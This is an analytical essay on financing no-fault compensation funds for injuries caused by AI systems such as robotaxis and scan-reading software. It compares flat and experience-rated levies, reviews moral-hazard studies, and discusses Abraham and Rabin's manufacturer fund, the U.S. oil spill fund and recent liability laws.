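A fund that covered only bodily harm could use an ordinary injury schedule, because a broken leg needs the same treatment whether a robot, a taxi or a staircase caused it. New Zealand pays for all three under one scheme. The variety of harms AI systems can cause is a stronger objection to funds that would also pay for lost savings, damaged reputations or discrimination.

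### Low payments and the right to refuse them

No-fault schemes usually pay less than a successful lawsuit. Erdélyi and Erdélyi say this is because the schemes have limited money and so adopt arbitrary restrictions. Totaro and Raso haven't decided how their fund would treat pain and suffering.

Compensation schemes for victims of violent crime can pay very little. In July 2015 an attacker left a Spanish man in Ireland with serious injuries, including permanent loss of vision. The Irish compensation tribunal gave him €642.62 for out-of-pocket expenses and nothing for pain and suffering. In October 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that this could not be the "fair and appropriate" compensation that EU law requires for such victims, according to Irish Legal News' *CJEU*. The court did not require full damages but ruled out symbolic sums, as eucrim's *CJEU Strengthens Protection of Crime Victims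 by Requiring Compensation for Non-Material Harm* explains. The ruling concerns crime victims and would not bind an AI fund, though the directive's clause on compensation schemes also refers to compensating people "appropriately".

Whether a low payment is a bad deal depends on what the victim gives up. Suppose a pedestrian has lost $200,000 and a lawyer would take a third of any damages. If the chance of winning is 30%, a lawsuit is worth about $40,000 on average, so an immediate $80,000 from a fund is much better. If the chance is 90%, the lawsuit is worth about $120,000, and the pedestrian should refuse the fund's offer.

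Victims should therefore keep the right to sue until they have seen the fund's offer, as Erdélyi and Erdélyi recommend. People with strong cases would go to court instead of taking the money, but the fund would lose little, since it exists for people who can't win there. A fund that barred lawsuits from the start and then paid badly would be worse for many victims than no fund.

### Paying without naming anyone responsible

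A family doesn't learn from a fund's payment who was responsible. Erdélyi and Erdélyi note that compensation funds offer less transparency and publicity than a trial, and that some victims value these more than money. Totaro and Raso acknowledge that if most claims go to a fund, judges will have fewer chances to decide what reasonable care means for an autonomous vehicle, which could hurt the victims who do sue.

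Lawsuits provide answers less reliably than this objection implies, because so many end in secret settlements. Tran argues that a fund's records of which systems hurt people, and in what circumstances, would help regulators and developers correct recurring faults. The American vaccine programme already tracks claims and compensated injuries.

A fund could also investigate after it pays. It would first check that a vehicle hit the pedestrian, and start covering treatment and lost wages within weeks. Its engineers could then spend months studying the taxi's logs and publish a report that named the company and explained the mistake. Haykel describes an American oil spill fund that compensates people first and pursues the polluter afterwards. A company that disputed the findings could challenge them without delaying anyone's payment.

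A published report on a crash isn't a court judgment, and the family of someone killed by a driverless taxi may want to question the company's managers in public. The fund could offer them a hearing, or cover funeral costs and lost income while still letting them sue for a ruling that the company broke its duty. Either would cost the company more than a quiet payment, so companies that finance a fund to avoid lawsuits would probably resist both.

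## Who should pay into the fund, and would the payers still have reason to be careful?

The companies whose systems injure people should pay most of the cost, and a company whose systems hurt more people should pay more. Insurers call it experience rating when each payer's contribution depends on its own record of claims. A flat levy, which charges everyone the same rate, can raise as much money but gives a dangerous company less reason to improve. Studies of car insurance have produced mixed results on whether no-fault compensation makes drivers less careful. Studies of workplaces are more encouraging, because employers seem to respond when their premiums depend on their claims.

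### What a levy could count

| Charge on | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Litres of fuel | A few fuel companies can collect it | Electric cars pay nothing |
| Vehicles | Governments already register them | A robotaxi that works all day pays the same as a car that rarely leaves the garage |
| Miles driven by software | Companies that do more driving pay more | Somebody has to check the mileage |
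| Doses, scans or other uses | Companies that sell more pay more | Safe and dangerous products pay the same |
| Revenue | Company accounts already record it | Free software pays nothing |
| Computing power used in training | There are only a few large payers | A huge model may injure nobody, while a small braking program may injure hundreds |
| Past claims | Companies that cause more injuries pay more | New companies have no record |

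A fuel levy was a sensible choice when nearly every car burned fuel, because people who drive more buy more. Electric cars weaken that link. South Africa's fund recently failed to get an increase that would have raised its levy by a third, to about 18 American cents a litre, according to The Rio Times' *South Africa Road Accident Fund Eyes US$0.18 Fuel Levy* (2026). If fuel sales fell by a quarter, the fund would need an increase of that size to keep the same income.

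At the current rate of about 13.5 cents a litre, the operator of a petrol taxi that covers 100,000 km a year and uses 8 litres per 100 km pays roughly $1,100 a year into the fund. The operator of an electric robotaxi covering the same distance pays nothing. People who still drive petrol and diesel cars would be left to pay, and many of them can't afford a new electric one.

Other countries have found ways to charge vehicles that use no petrol. New Zealand's accident fund collects part of its money from petrol and part from the annual vehicle licence, and owners of diesel cars pay more for the licence. Britain announced in November 2025 that it would charge electric cars 3 pence a mile from April 2028. This tax will not go to crash victims, but a road injury fund could collect its levy the same way.

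For a program that reads scans, the levy could be charged per scan instead of per mile. If the program's mistakes lead to one payment of $100,000 for every 20,000 scans, a levy of $5 a scan would cover the payments. The American vaccine programme similarly uses a tax on each dose.

Levies based on revenue or computing power would match the risk of injury less closely. A company could earn billions from a model that writes advertisements, while a hospital that builds a diagnostic program for its own patients has no sales of it to tax. Training computation shows how large a model is, but not how many people use it or whether it controls anything that can hurt them. A levy on computation might suit a reserve for rare disasters caused by the most capable models, but not a fund for common injuries such as broken legs.

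### A flat levy and an experience-rated one

Suppose developers A and B each drive 50 million miles a year. A's cars cause 2 injury claims per million miles and B's cause 6, and each claim costs the fund $40,000. A's 100 claims cost $4 million and B's 300 claims cost $12 million, so a flat levy to cover the $16 million total would be 16 cents a mile. Under experience rating, which bases each developer's levy on its own claims, A would pay 8 cents a mile and B would pay 24.

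B's engineers then find a fix that would halve its claims but cost $4 million a year.

| | Flat levy | Experience-rated levy |
|---|---|---|
| A pays now | $8 million | $4 million |
| B pays now | $8 million | $12 million |
| B pays after the fix | $5 million | $6 million |
| B saves on the levy | $3 million | $6 million |
| B's position after paying for the fix | $1 million worse off | $2 million better off |

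The fix would prevent 150 injuries a year and save the fund $6 million, so it is worth spending $4 million on. But under the flat levy, half of the saving goes to A, which did nothing to earn it. With 20 companies of equal size, B would keep only a twentieth of the saving, or $300,000.

Experience rating rewards companies late, because funds usually set rates from several past years of claims. If B's rate depended on its average claims over the previous three years, B would save nothing in the first year, $2 million in the second, $4 million in the third and $6 million a year after that. It would take six years to recover what it had spent. A company that expects to replace its software in two years might not spend the money.

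The levy also depends on what the fund pays rather than what victims lose. If the average injury costs the victim $60,000, the fix prevents $9 million of harm a year. But B saves only $6 million, so it would reject the fix at a price of $7 million. A fund that pays victims less than they lose therefore also gives payers less reason to prevent injuries.

Luck can distort a small company's claims record. A developer as safe as A that drives only one million miles a year should expect two claims a year, but by chance it would have none in about one year in seven and five or more in about one year in twenty. Luck would rarely change B's total of 300 claims by more than about 12%. A fund could therefore base large developers' rates almost entirely on their own records, and small developers' rates on a mixture of their own record and the industry average.

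A developer that pays for each claim also has a reason to dispute claims or fail to report them. The fund should therefore accept reports from victims and hospitals, and the developer should not decide whether a claim is paid.

### Does no-fault car insurance lead to more deaths?

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else will bear the cost. No-fault car insurance could cause it, because most no-fault laws limit lawsuits against careless drivers, who then have less to lose from a crash.

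Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, compared the 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. Most no-fault states had limited lawsuits and made insurance compulsory at the same time, and earlier studies had not separated the two effects. Cohen and Dehejia estimated that the limits on lawsuits alone raised road deaths by about 6%.

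They also found that road deaths rose when compulsory insurance reduced the number of uninsured drivers. People who had driven without cover and had reason to worry about being sued apparently became less careful once an insurer would pay.

Other researchers have reached different conclusions about much the same period. According to Cohen and Dehejia, a 1982 study by Landes found that no-fault laws had increased deaths, but Zador and Lund found the opposite in 1986 when they repeated the analysis with more years of data. Two other studies found no significant effect. *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents* (2001), a report from the RAND research institute on accidents between 1967 and 1989, found no evidence that no-fault laws had raised fatal accident rates in the 16 states that adopted them between 1971 and 1976.

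Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001), in *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, studied every state from 1968 to 1994. They allowed for the possibility that states with unusual accident rates were more likely to adopt no-fault. They found significantly more deaths under no-fault, as they had in their working paper covering 1982 to 1994.

The two studies that tried hardest to isolate the effect of the law found that it increased deaths. But the estimates rest on a small group of states that changed their laws in the same few years, when fuel prices, speed limits and drinking laws were also changing. The 6% figure could easily be too high.

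Even if the estimate is right, it measures the effect of protecting careless drivers from lawsuits, not of paying victims. A fund can pay a pedestrian without asking who was at fault and then recover the money from whoever caused the crash. South Africa does nearly the reverse. It makes victims prove fault and then seldom reclaims the money from the careless driver.

### Do employers respond to experience rating?

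Workers' compensation is a better test, because many employers' premiums depend on their own claims. Ontario introduced this practice, called experience rating, in its forestry and construction industries in 1984. The economists Bruce and Atkins estimated in 1993 that death rates then fell by about 40% in forestry and 25% in construction.

In 1990, Moore and Viscusi compared American states and industries with different workers' compensation benefits and death rates. Higher benefits raise premiums for dangerous employers, which should encourage safety. Moore and Viscusi estimated that without workers' compensation, workplace deaths would be up to a third more common.

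Deaths are a good measure here because employers can't easily hide them. Figures for minor injuries are less reliable, since employers can lower their premiums by discouraging claims as well as by preventing accidents. Other things may also have made logging and building safer in the years the Ontario estimates cover, but the size of the fall suggests that premiums mattered.

### Are AI developers more like drivers or employers?

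Drivers already have a strong reason to avoid crashes, since they may die in them. A software engineer does not risk injury when a robotaxi hits a pedestrian. Having to pay for injuries is therefore a more important reason for a developer to be careful than for a driver, and removing it could do more harm than the 6% suggests.

Developers otherwise resemble employers. A company deciding whether to fit a better sensor is probably comparing costs, unlike a driver who looks at a phone for two seconds. Its decision also applies to every car in the fleet, so a levy that changes one decision could prevent hundreds of injuries.

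The comparison with employers is weakest for general-purpose models. A logging company can see its own workers and machines, but a company that sells access to a language model may not know that a clinic uses it to schedule vaccinations, and could not have trained the clinic's nurses to check the schedule. Charging the model's developer for every scheduling mistake might make it withdraw from medicine without making any clinic safer. The clinic, or the company that built the scheduling program, is usually better placed to prevent the harm.

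Developers also worry about more than claims. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman in San Francisco in 2023, California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. The settlement was small by comparison. Robotaxi companies will probably stay fairly careful whatever levy they pay, because a single bad crash can close the business. The maker of a program that wrongly clears a few scans a month may never appear in the news, so the levy matters more for keeping that company careful.

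### Making payers keep part of the risk

*On the Road Again*, a study of car insurance and road deaths, mentions two partial remedies for moral hazard that economists proposed around 1970. An insurer can leave part of the loss uncovered, or it can watch its customers more closely.

An AI fund could do the first without giving victims any less. It would pay the whole claim, then collect the first $20,000 from the developer responsible and share the rest through a flat levy. In the example, B would pay $10 million a year before the fix and $5.5 million after it. The $4.5 million saving is more than the fix costs, so B would make the fix even though the levy still covered half of each claim.

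Under closer monitoring, the fund's engineers would examine logs and software changes, and the fund would raise the rate of a company that doesn't keep proper records. This costs money, but it can reveal a dangerous update before the claims arrive, whereas experience rating can respond only after people have been hurt.

### Abraham and Rabin's plan for manufacturers

Abraham and Rabin (2019) give the most detailed plan for charging the makers of driverless cars in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility*. They would have Congress create a national fund, financed by manufacturers, to cover bodily injuries arising from the operation of cars that never need a human to take over in an emergency. Victims would not have to prove a defect, and in return they could sue the manufacturer only for punitive damages.

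The fund would pay all medical costs except small contributions by the patient, and up to $1 million in lost wages. It would also pay up to $500,000 for lasting injuries, according to a schedule, and up to $1 million to the family of someone who died. Car buyers could pay extra to raise the limits, for example to $10 million. Motor insurers would pass claims to the fund for a commission, much as they do for American flood insurance, so that victims would not have to deal with a distant government office.

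At first, manufacturers would pay according to their market share. Once there was enough data, the fund would charge each one according to how often and how badly its cars injured people. Parts suppliers would pay nothing directly, because manufacturers can deal with them through contracts.

Abraham and Rabin considered making car owners insure themselves instead, but rejected this because owners have no control over how the car drives. Owners could influence safety only by getting insurance quotes before choosing a car and avoiding models that are expensive to insure. Charging the manufacturer directly is simpler, because otherwise the manufacturer would have to notice the lost sales, work out that insurance was the reason, and then change the design.

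Abraham and Rabin would charge a manufacturer even for accidents it could not yet prevent. Suppose two driverless cars collide because the radio link that should have warned them failed in one of them. The passengers in the car whose link worked would claim through that car's manufacturer, which did nothing wrong. They argue that this manufacturer would have a reason to invent a way of avoiding cars with broken links. This rule would also avoid a dispute over which link had failed.

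Abraham and Rabin contrast this with a proposal by the legal scholar Geistfeld, who would protect a manufacturer from claims about its design if tests showed that its cars were at least twice as safe as conventional ones. They object that courts do not normally excuse a design just because it is safer than an obsolete one. The proposal would also remove B's reason to improve its cars. If human drivers caused 12 claims per million miles, B's cars, at 6, would just qualify, and B would have no design claims left to avoid by making them safer.

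### Gaps in the plan

Abraham and Rabin's fund would start only when a quarter of all registered vehicles were highly automated. Americans have registered more than 280 million vehicles, so about 70 million would have to be highly automated first. Until then, victims would rely on existing law. Abraham and Rabin wanted to avoid building a new system for a few accidents, but a levy on miles could start with the first robotaxi.

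Market share is also an awkward basis for charging companies that run their own taxis and may never sell a car. Even if the fund counted vehicles instead of sales, a robotaxi that works 16 hours a day would pay the same as a family car parked for most of the week.

The plan's exceptions also bring back the question of fault. The fund would not cover injuries caused by an owner who carelessly failed to install an update or maintain the car. The fund would have to prove the carelessness, but if it did, an injured cyclist would have to sue the owner. Britain's system protects the cyclist better because the insurer pays first.

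In a review of the plan on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss each other's work, Ellen Bublick pointed out that rain, snow and badly designed roads also cause crashes. She thought scholars would have to decide when to attribute an accident to the car and when to its surroundings. Abraham and Rabin mostly avoid the question by charging the manufacturer for anything that arises from the car's operation. The manufacturer decides whether its software will drive on ice at all, so it is reasonable to charge it when a car skids, even if that may seem harsh. It has much less control over a dangerous junction, so there the fund should be able to recover some of the money from the road authority.

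Collisions with ordinary cars would cause the most trouble, since they would be common for decades. One of Abraham and Rabin's options is to let the people in the ordinary car claim from the fund too, but the manufacturer would then pay for injuries to a drunk driver who hit its car. As a compromise, they suggest that an injury should not count as arising from the driverless car's operation if the other driver was grossly careless and the driverless car played almost no part. The fund would need someone to decide whether both conditions were met.

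### Would the safest companies stay out?

If joining is voluntary, a flat levy can drive away the companies the fund most needs. Haykel warns that developers with the safest systems may opt out to avoid subsidising their riskier competitors. In the example, A pays 16 cents a mile into the fund although its own claims cost 8. If A leaves, the fund covers only B's claims and has to charge B 24 cents a mile.

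Abraham and Rabin worry that a manufacturer facing many lawsuits over a bad design could join the fund to save legal costs instead of redesigning the car. Under a flat levy, both things would happen at once, and the fund would fill up with companies like B.

Experience rating removes the subsidy but might not persuade A to stay. Suppose that only 25 of A's 100 victims could win a lawsuit, and that each case cost A $100,000 including legal fees. A would pay $2.5 million a year outside the fund and $4 million inside it. It might still stay to avoid the risk of a huge verdict like the one against Tesla, but a company confident in its lawyers would leave. The fund pays more people than the courts would, so somebody has to pay more. The reliable way to keep companies in the fund is to make membership compulsory, as countries do with motor insurance.

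### Pay first, reclaim later

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, an American federal fund, pays for cleaning up oil spills and for losses such as damaged property and lost profits, but not for bodily injuries. Congress authorised its use in 1990, after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. The fund can pay straight away and then reclaim the money from whoever is legally responsible. The responsible party can rarely avoid liability by showing that it was careful, although the law usually limits how much it owes.

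*The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that a tax on each barrel of oil provided most of the oil spill fund's money. The rate rose from 5 cents in 1990 to 9 cents by 2017. A refinery with a perfect record paid the same rate as one with a history of spills, so the reason to be careful came from the threat of having to pay for the damage.

The U.S. oil spill fund recovers little money from polluters. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Oil Pollution Act (OPA) Frequently Asked Questions* puts recent recoveries at about $7 million to $14 million a year. In nearly half of spills, officials can't identify the source or a responsible party. Some of the others come from abandoned or uninsured sites, and the fund generally can't recover costs above the polluter's liability limit.

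Polluters pay more than these figures show, because large companies often pay victims directly. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster released more than 100 million gallons of oil in 2010, BP and the other companies responsible paid about $67 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. None of that counted towards the limit on what the fund can spend on one spill, which is now $1.5 billion. If a small company had caused the same disaster, the fund would have covered only a fraction of the damage.

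An AI fund could face the same problem after a mass hacking or a faulty update to a whole fleet. A limit on payouts for each event, like the one in Sweden's patient insurance, would protect the fund but leave victims with less compensation. Compulsory insurance for developers, or a government guarantee above the limit, would cover such large losses better than a larger levy.

The fund should be able to recover its money more easily after a robotaxi crash than after most oil spills, because the taxi usually has a number plate, a licensed operator and a log. But it also needs a rule like the one for oil polluters, who owe the money without proof of carelessness. If it had to prove negligence or a defect, it would struggle just as motor and workers' compensation insurers do.

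A fund with an experience-rated levy would have little need to sue its own members. B already pays 24 cents a mile because of its claims, and suing B for the same injuries would charge it twice. The fund would still need the right to recover money from outsiders, such as hackers, careless repair shops and companies that had avoided the levy.

The oil fund also shows how politics can interrupt a levy. The tax lapsed from 1995 until 2006 and again in 2019, and according to the IRS, the US tax agency, the law ended it again after 31 December 2025. The fund could manage without the tax for a while, since it held $9.6 billion at the end of the 2024 financial year and earned more in interest that year than it had recently been spending. A new AI fund would have no such reserve, so it would need to collect money for a year or two before paying compensation, or begin with a government loan.

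### Free models with nobody to charge

In 2011 the IRS decided that crude oil from oil sands was not subject to the per-barrel tax that finances the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund. The fund still pays to clean up spills of that oil, because the law on spills covers oil of any kind. An AI fund could make the same mistake if it covered injuries from every system but charged only the companies that sell systems.

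Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to use for free. The developer may not know who uses the model and may earn nothing from it. A university or a foreign company may have released the weights years before an injury. If somebody builds a free model into a delivery robot and the robot breaks a pedestrian's leg, a levy on model sales would have collected nothing from that model.

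The simplest answer is to charge whoever deploys the system. The company that sells or runs a delivery robot is easy to find, whatever model it uses, and it can test the robot before putting it on the pavement. Charging by the robot's mileage would also give the company no reason to choose a free model just to avoid the levy.

A small surcharge on every developer could pay for injuries caused by robots that hobbyists build at home and robots that nobody can trace. If these claims came to a tenth of the $16 million in the example, each developer would pay another 1.6 cents a mile. Motor insurers already pay for uninsured drivers in much the same way, though companies would complain about paying for other people's machines.

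### Who pays in the end

Companies will try to pass the levy on to their customers, but an experience-rated levy would still serve its purpose. Under a flat levy of 16 cents a mile, A and B would each add $1.60 to the price of a 10-mile ride. Under experience rating, A would add 80 cents and B $2.40. If the service is otherwise the same, passengers will tend to choose A, and more of the driving will shift to the safer company.

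Raising the money through car prices can still be unfair. Abraham and Rabin note that poorer buyers would pay as much towards the fund as richer ones, although richer victims would get more for lost wages. This is one reason for their $1 million limit. They also suggest a tax credit for early buyers of driverless cars, who would otherwise pay to compensate people injured in ordinary ones.

A monopoly can pass on its levy more easily than a company with rivals. If only one company's robotaxis served a city, it could raise fares to cover the levy, and passengers could not switch to a rival. It would still have reason to make a fix that cost less than the claims it prevented, because it could keep the difference. Hospitals are in a similar position to those passengers when one company supplies the scan-reading program for all their equipment. In a public health service, taxpayers would bear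 the cost.

### Laws and proposals in 2025 and 2026

Proposals to make AI developers finance compensation for injuries have come mostly from scholars and campaigners. The best-known American bills of 2025 on AI liability would have reduced what developers owed. Haykel describes two of them:

- California's SB 813 would have let private organisations, chartered by the state's attorney general, certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained protection from some lawsuits.
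- The federal RISE Act would protect developers when licensed professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish enough about how the systems work.

Haykel thinks the certifying organisations might compete for developers' business by being lenient. Neither bill would create a fund, so patients who lost the right to sue a developer would get nothing in exchange. They might still have a claim against the doctor, but only if the doctor was careless.

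California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to buy insurance or contribute to a fund. The EU's AI Act doesn't require developers to insure against injuries either, although the European Parliament called in 2020 for compulsory insurance for high-risk AI systems.

Compulsory cover is more common for particular uses of AI. California requires companies testing driverless cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, and Australia's planned safety law would require insurance from the companies responsible for automated driving systems. Neither rule helps the pedestrian in the first test case, because the company may owe nothing.

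A levy on AI revenue has also attracted support as a response to job losses. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on what companies earn from language models, with the government distributing the money. Revenue is a reasonable thing to tax for that purpose, since a company that replaces more workers will probably earn more, but it is a poor measure of how many people a company injures.

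Haykel suggests that the law could protect developers from lawsuits on the condition that they pass outside audits and pay into a no-fault fund. Developers would know roughly what they owed, and victims would be paid without a trial. But without the threat of lawsuits, almost all the financial pressure to prevent injuries would have to come from the levy. Under a flat levy, B would have passed its audit, paid its 16 cents a mile and still had no financial reason to spend $4 million on the fix.
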